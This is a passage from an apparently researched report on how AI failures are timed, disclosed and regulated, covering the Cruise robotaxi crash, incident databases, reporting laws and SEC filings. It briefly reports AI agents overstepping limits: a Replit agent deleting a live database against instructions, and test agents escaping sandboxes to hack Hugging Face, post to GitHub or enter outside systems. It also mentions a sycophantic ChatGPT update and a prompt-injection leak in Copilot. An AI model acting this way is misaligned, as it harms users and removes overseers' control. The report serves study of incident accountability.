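The crash of a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023 is unusually well documented because investigations disclosed internal records. Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the California Public Utilities Commission. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and did not interview the regulators, but the times in its report come largely from messages and computer records.

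At about 9:29 pm on October 2, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a self-driving Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the date when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the regulator that licensed the cars, intervened.

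| Clock | Event | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of the crash | Cruise's alert system pages staff | Within 20 minutes |
| First response | Cruise posts a press statement | 3 hours 24 minutes |
| Detection of the dragging | An engineer tells colleagues in the company's incident channel | 6 hours 16 minutes |
| Containment in California | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | 22 days |
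| Containment everywhere | Cruise pauses its driverless fleet | 24 days |
| Lasting fix, supervised test cars | Cruise has installed new software | At most 31 days |
| Lasting fix, driverless cars | Cruise promises the software before they return | No date |
| Redress | Payment to the woman | No date |

Even with this much evidence, it is debatable when Cruise detected the dragging. The car's full video was available from 2:14 am, but nobody received a notification until 6:28 am, when all the car's data had finished transferring. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the street, and his pictures were in a company database by 2:23 am. The engineer's message went out at 3:45 am. Cruise knew within about an hour of the crash if a contractor's knowledge counts as the company's, but not until the next morning if only its leaders' knowledge counts.

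The early press statement did not mention the dragging because the people who wrote it did not yet know about it. They mainly wanted to correct news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. But Cruise did not correct the public account once it knew more, and it showed journalists only the part of a video before its own car hit the woman. By morning, more than 100 employees had information about the dragging, including some who then briefed officials. A database that timed the first response would record that Cruise answered in under three and a half hours, although the answer omitted the part of the accident that its software had caused.

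Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. NHTSA had the full video during this time, because Cruise had sent it on October 3. An updated report in November described the dragging, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.

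Cruise took 24 days to pause its fleet partly because its engineers were searching past driving data and running simulations to find out whether the fault could recur. The circumstances were so rare that this took about three weeks, ending on October 23. Three days later, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so by that estimate a few more weeks on the road carried a small risk. But until it had the estimate, Cruise was running the cars without knowing how dangerous the fault was, and by then the DMV had already made the decision for it in California by suspending it.

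The recall shows why the date of an official filing is a poor substitute for the date of a fix. Cruise's first recall document is dated November 2, while the official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), is dated November 7. Both cover 950 units of the driverless software. A database could reasonably use either date, 31 or 36 days after the crash, but the repair took place on neither. Cruise had already installed the new software in its supervised test cars by November 2, and as of November 7 it had still only promised to install it in the driverless ones.

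Cruise may never have had to keep that promise. The end of its service finally removed the danger from the streets. Cruise restarted supervised driving on May 14, 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) for a later recall. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. When NHTSA, the federal regulator, closed its investigation on January 14, 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

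The penalties took longer than the software fix. *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) reported a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports almost exactly a year after the crash. A $500,000 criminal fine over the false report followed in November 2024. Neither sum was compensation for the injured woman, and the official documents do not record whether or when she received any.

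### Replit and ChatGPT

Timelines for other well-known failures are far less detailed. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database that a user's product depended on. Kumar and colleagues add that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes.

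This account gives only the month in which the harm began. Under the rule that Allmendinger and colleagues used, the start would become July 1, which could add up to 30 days to any delay calculated from it. Each of the other dates would need its own evidence. Containment came when the agent could no longer reach the live data, and redress would mean getting the lost data back. A lasting fix would be a technical barrier that stops an agent from deleting live data regardless of its instructions, since instructions had already failed. A single "resolved" date would be hard to interpret, because a user might recover everything the same evening and remain exposed to the same failure for months.

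According to OpenAI's account, it released a sycophantic ChatGPT update on April 25, 2025, began withdrawing it three days later, and published a detailed explanation four days after that. Containment was quick because OpenAI still had the previous version. Some expert testers had doubts before the release, so in a sense OpenAI noticed the problem before the harm began and did not act on it. A study that timed only the withdrawal would miss this.

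The lasting fix is harder to date. OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems, but this can be confirmed only when a later model fails the test and is not released. Withdrawing the update also did not help users who had already acted on its advice. An Air Canada customer did obtain redress for a chatbot's answer, but the ruling came in 2024, at least 13 months after the answer in November 2022.

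### Failures with no recorded end

Even if a researcher found the date of every reported fix in a database, the average time to a fix would be misleading, because it would leave out the failures that nobody had fixed yet. Statisticians call these *censored* cases because the record stopped before anyone observed a fix.

Counting only the incidents that were fixed can make companies look much faster than they are. In an invented example, a researcher follows ten incidents for a year. Companies fix four of them, after 2, 5, 30 and 200 days, and the other six are still unfixed when the year ends. The median for the four fixed incidents is 17.5 days, but the median for all ten is longer than a year, because fewer than half were fixed in that time. The researcher can also report that 30% were fixed within 30 days and 40% within 200.

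Real incidents enter a database at different times, so researchers cannot follow all of them for equally long. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which recalculates the unfixed share at each fix, using only the cases still under observation. Suppose that two of the six unfixed incidents were recent, and that observation of them stopped after 20 and 100 days. At the first fix there are ten cases under observation and nine remain unfixed. At the second, eight of nine remain. By day 30 one recent case has dropped out, so six of seven remain, and by day 200 it is four of five. Multiplying the shares gives

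9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 ≈ 0.55.

An estimated 45% of incidents have a fix by day 200, slightly more than the 40% from a simple count but still too few to give a median time to a fix.

The method assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to their chances of a fix. News coverage probably violates this assumption, because reporters lose interest both in failures that drag on without developments and in those that the company has quietly settled.

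Silent repairs cause a separate problem, because a failure with no reported fix may still have been fixed. If two of the six open incidents in the first example had been fixed without announcement after 10 and 50 days, six of the ten would have a fix and the median would fall from more than a year to 125 days. No statistical method can recover those two dates from the news. In the AIAAIC figures, companies made a known repair in at most 31% of incidents, so the median would remain unknown even if every one of those repairs had an exact date.

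A censored failure might still be fixed later, but a withdrawn product, such as the Cruise cars, will not be, so researchers should count withdrawal as a separate outcome. Otherwise a company that scrapped a dangerous system after a month would look the same as one that left it running and unrepaired. For any of these calculations, database editors would need to record the date of any fix and the date someone last checked whether the failure continued.

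## How do failures become public, and who must report them?

AI failures usually become public when someone outside the company exposes them, although no general database records how often this happens. Few laws require companies to report failures, and those that do mostly cover a small group of developers and keep the reports confidential. The main exception is the US reporting system for automated vehicle crashes, whose data anyone can download.

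### Who exposes a failure

Journalists are best at finding failures with visible results. Futurism could examine Sports Illustrated's author profiles because they were on a public website. A hiring tool that rejects the wrong people leaves no similar public evidence for a reporter to examine.

Victims know what happened to them but seldom why. Jake Moffatt, for example, could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had told him, but not what had caused the error. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but this takes time, and the two sides may settle before the documents become public.

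Regulators can demand records without suing. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, had the full video of the Cruise crash by the next day, while journalists did not. But a regulator needs a reason to start looking, such as a complaint or a news story.

Outside researchers sometimes find a fault before it hurts anyone. In June 2025, according to Kumar and colleagues, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the recipient never clicked on it. They documented no harm to a customer. Researchers can also test products already in use if they have access to the system or its results, as the University of Michigan team did with Epic's sepsis model.

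The company whose system failed usually has the best evidence of why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases lack much of what investigators need to find a cause, such as an agent's activity logs and the reasoning text it generated. They recommend that developers and deployers keep these records and give them to investigators on request. Even with these records, the cause may remain uncertain, as it did for OpenAI after the sycophantic ChatGPT update.

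Employees can reveal failures that their company would rather keep private. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some employees who report serious dangers. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The new protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws.

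### How the route affects the record

The most detailed count of disclosure routes comes from Kumar and colleagues' registry of AI agent incidents. One route is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a vulnerability reports it to the company so that the company can fix it. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether each recorded event had caused real harm, meaning a consequence for an actual person or organisation.

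| Route | Records | With real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Coordinated disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Coordinated disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 records, more than half the registry, but only five cases of real harm. In one, a demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part.

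Much of this pattern follows from the definitions. Researchers report vulnerabilities so that companies can fix them before anyone exploits them, and these records should therefore contain little harm. The category "failure without an adversary" describes the cause of a failure and doesn't identify who revealed it, so the registry can't be used to count the failures that companies disclosed themselves.

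The mix of routes still affects estimates of how often agents cause harm. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system had itself taken the action, and 24% of these involved real harm. One security research site was the main source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm. Excluding those 75 records raises the share to 31%.

The same effect makes independent agents look especially harmful. Among the 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. But 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents concerned attacks in the wild or failures without an adversary, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry so that each type of agent had the same mix of routes, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants. Some of the groups used in this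 adjustment contain only one or two records, so the result does not prove that autonomy makes no difference.

The registry has other weaknesses. The team searched in English, and its employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. But the paper's basic warning also applies to the general databases. The AIID would probably classify most of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations as "issues" rather than incidents and leave them out, so any difference in harm rates between the two collections would mostly reflect their rules for what to include.

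### Why companies keep their incident records to themselves

McGregor, the AIID's founder, had hoped companies would share their own incident data. In June 2026 he blamed their reluctance mainly on the risk that plaintiffs could obtain written records of harm.

McGregor thinks this risk is growing as courts begin to treat digital services as products that can be defective. He cites Character AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and the increasing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. Liability therefore gives the companies that can best explain a failure the strongest reason not to document it.

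Companies collect related material, such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". He advises companies to have their own lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liabilities. After a case like Air Canada's, for example, the lawyers might tell the engineers to check every answer about refunds against the current policy, without giving them a file on the customer who lost money.

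The liability explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Carmakers also face lawsuits over injuries, but they report crashes because a regulator orders them to. OpenAI explained its sycophantic update in some detail despite the risk of lawsuits. Companies may also stay silent to protect their reputation or trade secrets, or because contributing to a database brings them no benefit.

McGregor's remedy is a culture of blameless reporting, in which people treat the first occurrence of a failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. In US aviation, pilots, mechanics and others can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise unintentional violations that people report in time. These protections let people describe their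 own mistakes, which an outside investigator might never discover.

One objection to confidentiality is that it shields companies from the people they have harmed. California's yearly reports under SB 53 will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). Such reports would be little help to a customer choosing between two chatbots, or to a victim looking for other people harmed by the same product. The same objection applies to McGregor's advice to companies, because a process designed to avoid liability could also keep evidence from someone with a valid claim.

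Aviation does not give companies this kind of protection. Its reporting system shields individuals from a regulator's penalties, but injured passengers can still sue the airline. After a serious accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report that names the airline. The aviation precedent is a much better argument for confidential reporting of mistakes and near misses than for secrecy about a system that has already injured someone.

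Voluntary reporting has also worked poorly in healthcare, where *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that it left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The paper recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public, and setting up an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

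### What the laws require

No law yet in force matches that proposal. The table compares the main reporting duties with H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress.

| | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | No duty to publish | In effect postponed until at least December 2027 |
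| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to publish | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised totals, from 2027 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised totals, from 2028 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
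| H.R. 9333 | Volunteers | A federal programme | No deadline | Not yet decided | Bill |

All of the mandatory deadlines depend on what the company knows. If nobody at the company notices the failure, the clock does not start.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused it or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights.

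The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident.

This duty could reveal failures that journalists rarely find. The Act treats many uses of AI in hiring, education, credit and public benefits as high-risk, so a provider might have to report a discriminatory hiring tool even if no applicant had complained. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so in practice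 it is delayed too.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets limits for a first report, ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. The limit for a death is 10 days.

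Mengesha and colleagues criticise the two EU reporting duties because the reports go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them. They also consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow. Article 55 does at least cover corrective measures, which the American state laws do not.

**California.** According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

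1. someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of the model causes death or injury;
4. the model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

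A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a specified type, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human supervision. Air Canada's wrong advice, Gemini's pictures and the database that Replit's agent deleted would all fall well outside these definitions. The law also does not require organisations that only use a frontier model, such as an airline or a police force, to report incidents.

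The required report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to explain the cause, describe a fix or name anyone responsible for the system. It may amend the report when it learns more, but the law does not require it to.

California's public records law does not apply to these reports. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security. It also sends the legislature and the governor a yearly summary.

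**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same definitions but a much shorter deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Developers therefore cannot extend the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. Imminent danger to life again requires a warning within 24 hours.

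The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to report an incident. New York's reports contain the same four items as California's and are exempt from public disclosure. However, the new office may write further rules on reporting or publication, including on information after a critical incident, and could use this power to ask for the missing details about causes and repairs.

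Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Deborah Ross and two other members of the U.S. House introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) on June 18, 2026. The revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support a national database of AI flaws. A flaw here is a condition or behaviour that allows a system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

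Reporting under the bill would be voluntary. For actual incidents, the bill would only have NIST bring interested groups together to develop definitions and guidelines, and to assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would have three years to report to Congress. The bill fits McGregor's advice that governments should start with security, where companies already share data on flaws.

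A competing U.S. House bill introduced a week later, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), would require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. There is no sign that Congress had passed either bill by December 2026.

### The test failures of 2026

California concluded that a series of break-ins in 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). During testing, OpenAI's agents had escaped their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, the news site that published the article, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

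This is a reasonable reading of the law. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than catastrophic damage can qualify as a reportable incident only if the model deceived its developer, and the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. But under this reading, a developer's system can attack another company without the developer having to tell the state.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had given access. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew, and when. Their account could therefore help other engineers understand the failure, but it left out a question central to accountability. According to the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI also disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that OpenAI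 had paused that model.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order does not by itself change SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

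Anthropic made similar disclosures between July and September 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic publicly criticized the models' behavior as reckless.

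These self-reports show that fear of lawsuits does not always keep companies silent. But the failures arose in tests, not in customers' use of a product, so the reports are weak evidence of what a company would disclose after its product had harmed customers. The intrusions also affected outside organisations, which might have discovered them on their own. In each case the company chose what to tell the public, even where outsiders checked part of the account.

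### Which authorities publish reports?

None of the authorities that receive reports under the AI laws appears to have published any by December 2026. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* has a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. The page displayed no incident reports as of August 2026. The office's first anonymised summary is due in 2027, and New York's is due in 2028.

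Public documents therefore don't show whether developers have reported many incidents, a few or none. Even the summaries may reveal little, because if only two or three developers file reports in a year, the state may have to leave out most details to keep them anonymous. The summaries also cannot show whether companies failed to report incidents they should have.

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or advanced driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under a revised order that took effect in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days, including those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. They can report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly.

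NHTSA publishes the crash data, including the company's name, the vehicle's make and model, and the severity of any injuries. Companies can ask it to withhold some items, including the written description of the crash, as confidential business information, so the public often learns that a crash happened but not how.

A news-based collection like the AIID may miss many reported failures. Dixon and Frase cite more than 736 reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot between 2019 and 2023, while the entire AIID held 547 incidents of all kinds in September 2023. The difference does not measure how many records are missing, because the AIID groups some similar events together.

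The crash data have gaps. Some cars automatically send crash data to the manufacturer and others do not, so one company may report more crashes than another only because it learns of more. The reports also omit the miles driven with each system, which are needed to compare crash rates. They do not record what the company changed after a crash, but NHTSA's public recall files do for recalled vehicles.

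A legal duty to report does not guarantee an honest report, as Cruise's incomplete reports to NHTSA showed. NHTSA could check those reports against video, but California's Office of Emergency Services would often have no comparable evidence for checking a developer's short statement.

Mandatory reporting is also unusually easy to impose for crashes, because a collision is easy to recognise and NHTSA already had authority over vehicle safety when it issued the order. To impose a similar duty for chatbots, regulators would first have to define which failures must be reported. Wrong answers are too common to serve as the trigger, while a threshold of a death or $1 billion in damage would exclude nearly every failure that customers experience.

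## Do listed companies tell investors about their AI failures?

Companies listed in the United States often warn investors that AI could cause harm, but they rarely disclose particular failures. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the official filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). For half of the incidents, the companies had not mentioned that kind of risk either beforehand or in their next regular report.

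### Why securities filings are a useful check

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish annual reports. US companies must also publish quarterly reports and file "current reports" on important events in between. These documents fill some of the gaps in news-based databases, because companies have to file them whether or not a journalist asks, and can be liable for false or misleading statements.

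The reports may become less frequent, because the SEC has proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argues that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. By August 8, 2026, 99.5% of more than 170,000 comment letters opposed the proposal, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

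Companies only have to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. A chatbot's cruel message to one user could easily not be material for a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet.

The law is also stricter about what a company writes than what it leaves out. Private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the SEC's Rule 10b-5(b), although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company can face legal action for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. A broad warning is therefore fairly safe, as long as it does not imply that nothing has gone wrong yet.

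### How the researchers matched incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues started with the 9,001 incidents in their merged database. They used Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to read each record and the articles it cited, and to assign each incident one of 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The types include discrimination, loss of privacy, and false or misleading information. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92).

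The researchers then collected 18,229 filings that 328 companies made between January 2015 and September 2026. They extracted every sentence that mentioned AI, along with the sentences before and after it. They used the model to identify passages that named a harm AI could cause or had caused, and to assign the risk types. Remarks about investing in AI or facing competition from it did not count. The risk sections of the annual and quarterly reports contained 7,495 passages about AI, of which 2,367 named a type of harm.

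For each incident, the researchers checked the company's latest annual report and any quarterly reports since. They counted the risk as disclosed beforehand if the company had named that type of risk there. They then checked the company's next annual or quarterly report, this time also counting an incident as disclosed if the company had reported the event itself. If several companies were involved, disclosure by any one was enough.

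Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a company that files with the SEC. The researchers excluded 329 of these for lack of a suitable filing from before or after the incident, which left 1,901.

| When the company disclosed this kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

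The disclosures that the seven companies removed were about lawsuits that had ended or about temporary arrangements for reviewing content during remote work, so the companies were not reacting to the incidents. "After" covers only the next regular report, so a company in the last group may have added a warning later.

### What a match proves

In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. The chatbot called the student "a burden on society" and asked them to die. The student told CBS News that the message had frightened them for more than a day.

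The researchers classified this incident as exposure to toxic content. Alphabet had warned in its annual report of January 31, 2024, that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content" and several other problems, so the risk counted as disclosed beforehand. It repeated the warning in its next annual report, on February 5, 2025, adding only violations of publicity rights to the list. The incident therefore belongs to the 845 in the first row of the table, although neither report described what had happened to the student.

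A match shows only that the company had named that kind of risk, and many of the warnings were very general. To test the matching, two language models compared 94 of the 845 incidents with the passages matched to them. Each model classified the passage as describing the harm in 89 cases. But the first model classified 43 of its 89 passages as describing the harm only for the company's AI as a whole or for a different system. Tesla was more specific than most companies, because its reports discussed crashes with its Autopilot system engaged.

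The 99 risks that companies disclosed only after an incident may not have been reactions to it either. On August 15, 2023, Snapchat's My AI chatbot posted an unintelligible image as a public story, and Snapchat's owner, Snap, blamed a glitch. Snap's annual report in February had not mentioned any harm from AI, but its quarterly report in October warned that its AI products might not perform as intended. The same passage discussed investigations of My AI, including one by the UK's data protection regulator, which had issued a preliminary enforcement notice that month. The regulator's action seems a likelier reason for the new warning than the image.

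The researchers found 972 cases where a company disclosed a type of AI risk for the first time. Only 6% of these came within a year of an incident of the same type at that company. Companies added most of their warnings at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI.

### How often companies reported the failure itself

Of the 33 incidents that companies reported themselves, 27 appeared in current reports and six in regular ones. The count is fairly generous, because an incident counted even if the company reported a consequence, such as a recall or a lawsuit, without describing the failure.

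In another 23 cases (1%), a company made an existing warning more specific to the incident, for example by naming the product or the harm. Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing after a fatal crash. Naming a feature is much less informative than reporting the crash. In most of the other cases where the company had already disclosed the risk, it either left the warning unchanged (378 incidents) or changed it without adding anything about that kind of risk (368).

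The 1.7% covers only what companies told investors through the SEC. Companies also explain failures on their blogs and to journalists, as Google did after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. The figure therefore does not measure the share of AI failures that companies admit anywhere.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) reached a similar result slightly earlier, using a different method. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, they took 307 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 involving 21 US-listed companies and searched the company's filings from the 12 months after each one. Only four incidents (1.3%) appeared in enough detail to be recognisable. In another three, the company reported a legal consequence but did not clearly identify the incident.

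All seven of these incidents (2.3%) are the better comparison with the 1.7%, because Allmendinger and colleagues also counted legal consequences. The two studies are not fully independent, since both use the AIID and many of the same companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in the smaller study. Chincholikar and Chawla also checked whether companies were slow to report, but extending the search to 24 months did not raise the share. They also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents with no specific disclosure and found nothing their search had missed.

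The failures that companies disclosed to investors tended to be expensive or to involve lawsuits or regulators. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Companies made no specific disclosure about any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or any of the 57 errors by generative AI.

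Companies disclosed a higher share of severe incidents (two of 42) than of incidents that caused limited harm (four of 215), but there are far too few disclosures to tell whether more severe harm makes disclosure more likely.

The two studies differ more on how common general warnings are. Chincholikar and Chawla found general language about the same technology or the same harm for 278 of their 307 incidents (91%), but language that matched both for only 84 (27%). Allmendinger and colleagues' figure of about 50% lies between these because they required the same type of harm but not the same technology. The percentage depends so much on how close the match has to be that it can be used to argue either that companies are open about AI risks or that they are not.

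### Which kinds of failure companies warn about

Companies disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large. System failures here are cases in which an AI system makes mistakes, gives false information or comes under attack. The harms to society, which the study calls "social system harms", cover disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the wider information environment and the concentration of power.

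In one of the study's examples, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic in November 2024 after Google changed how its search engine ranks pages, threatening their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not disclose this type of risk before the incident or in its next report. The same lack of disclosure was found for all 65 incidents involving damage to the information environment.

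Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference depends on whether anyone can make the company pay. A driver injured in a crash can sue the carmaker, but people whose news becomes less reliable rarely have a legal claim. Discrimination and privacy violations fall between the two because victims can complain or seek compensation. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for fewer than half of these incidents.

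The wording of the warnings supports this explanation. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company disclosed at some point, the relevant passages mentioned only harm to the company itself, through fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation.

Disclosure also varied with the company's role. Companies had disclosed the kind of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had only supplied the AI system, 38% where they had both supplied and deployed it, and 24% where they had only deployed it. Deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products instead of discussing AI. Tesla could also account for part of the gap. It had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, and it would often appear only as the supplier because the study does not count private drivers as deployers.

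Large companies do not always disclose more than smaller ones. Amazon had disclosed the relevant kind of risk before only eight of 150 incidents. In December 2018, for instance, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident named no harm from AI. For a company of Amazon's size, one such accident may well be immaterial to investors.

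### Are companies becoming more open?

For 68% of incidents in 2022, the company did not disclose that kind of risk either before or after the incident. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 26%, but the number of such incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per quarter. The share fell because incidents with a disclosed risk grew from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026.

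Much of this growth comes from the spread of general warnings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk. If a company lists many possible AI harms in its annual report, the report will match more future incidents, even if the company never reports one.

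Harms to society were an exception to the trend. Companies failed to disclose the relevant risk for 99% of these incidents before 2024 and still for 96% since then.

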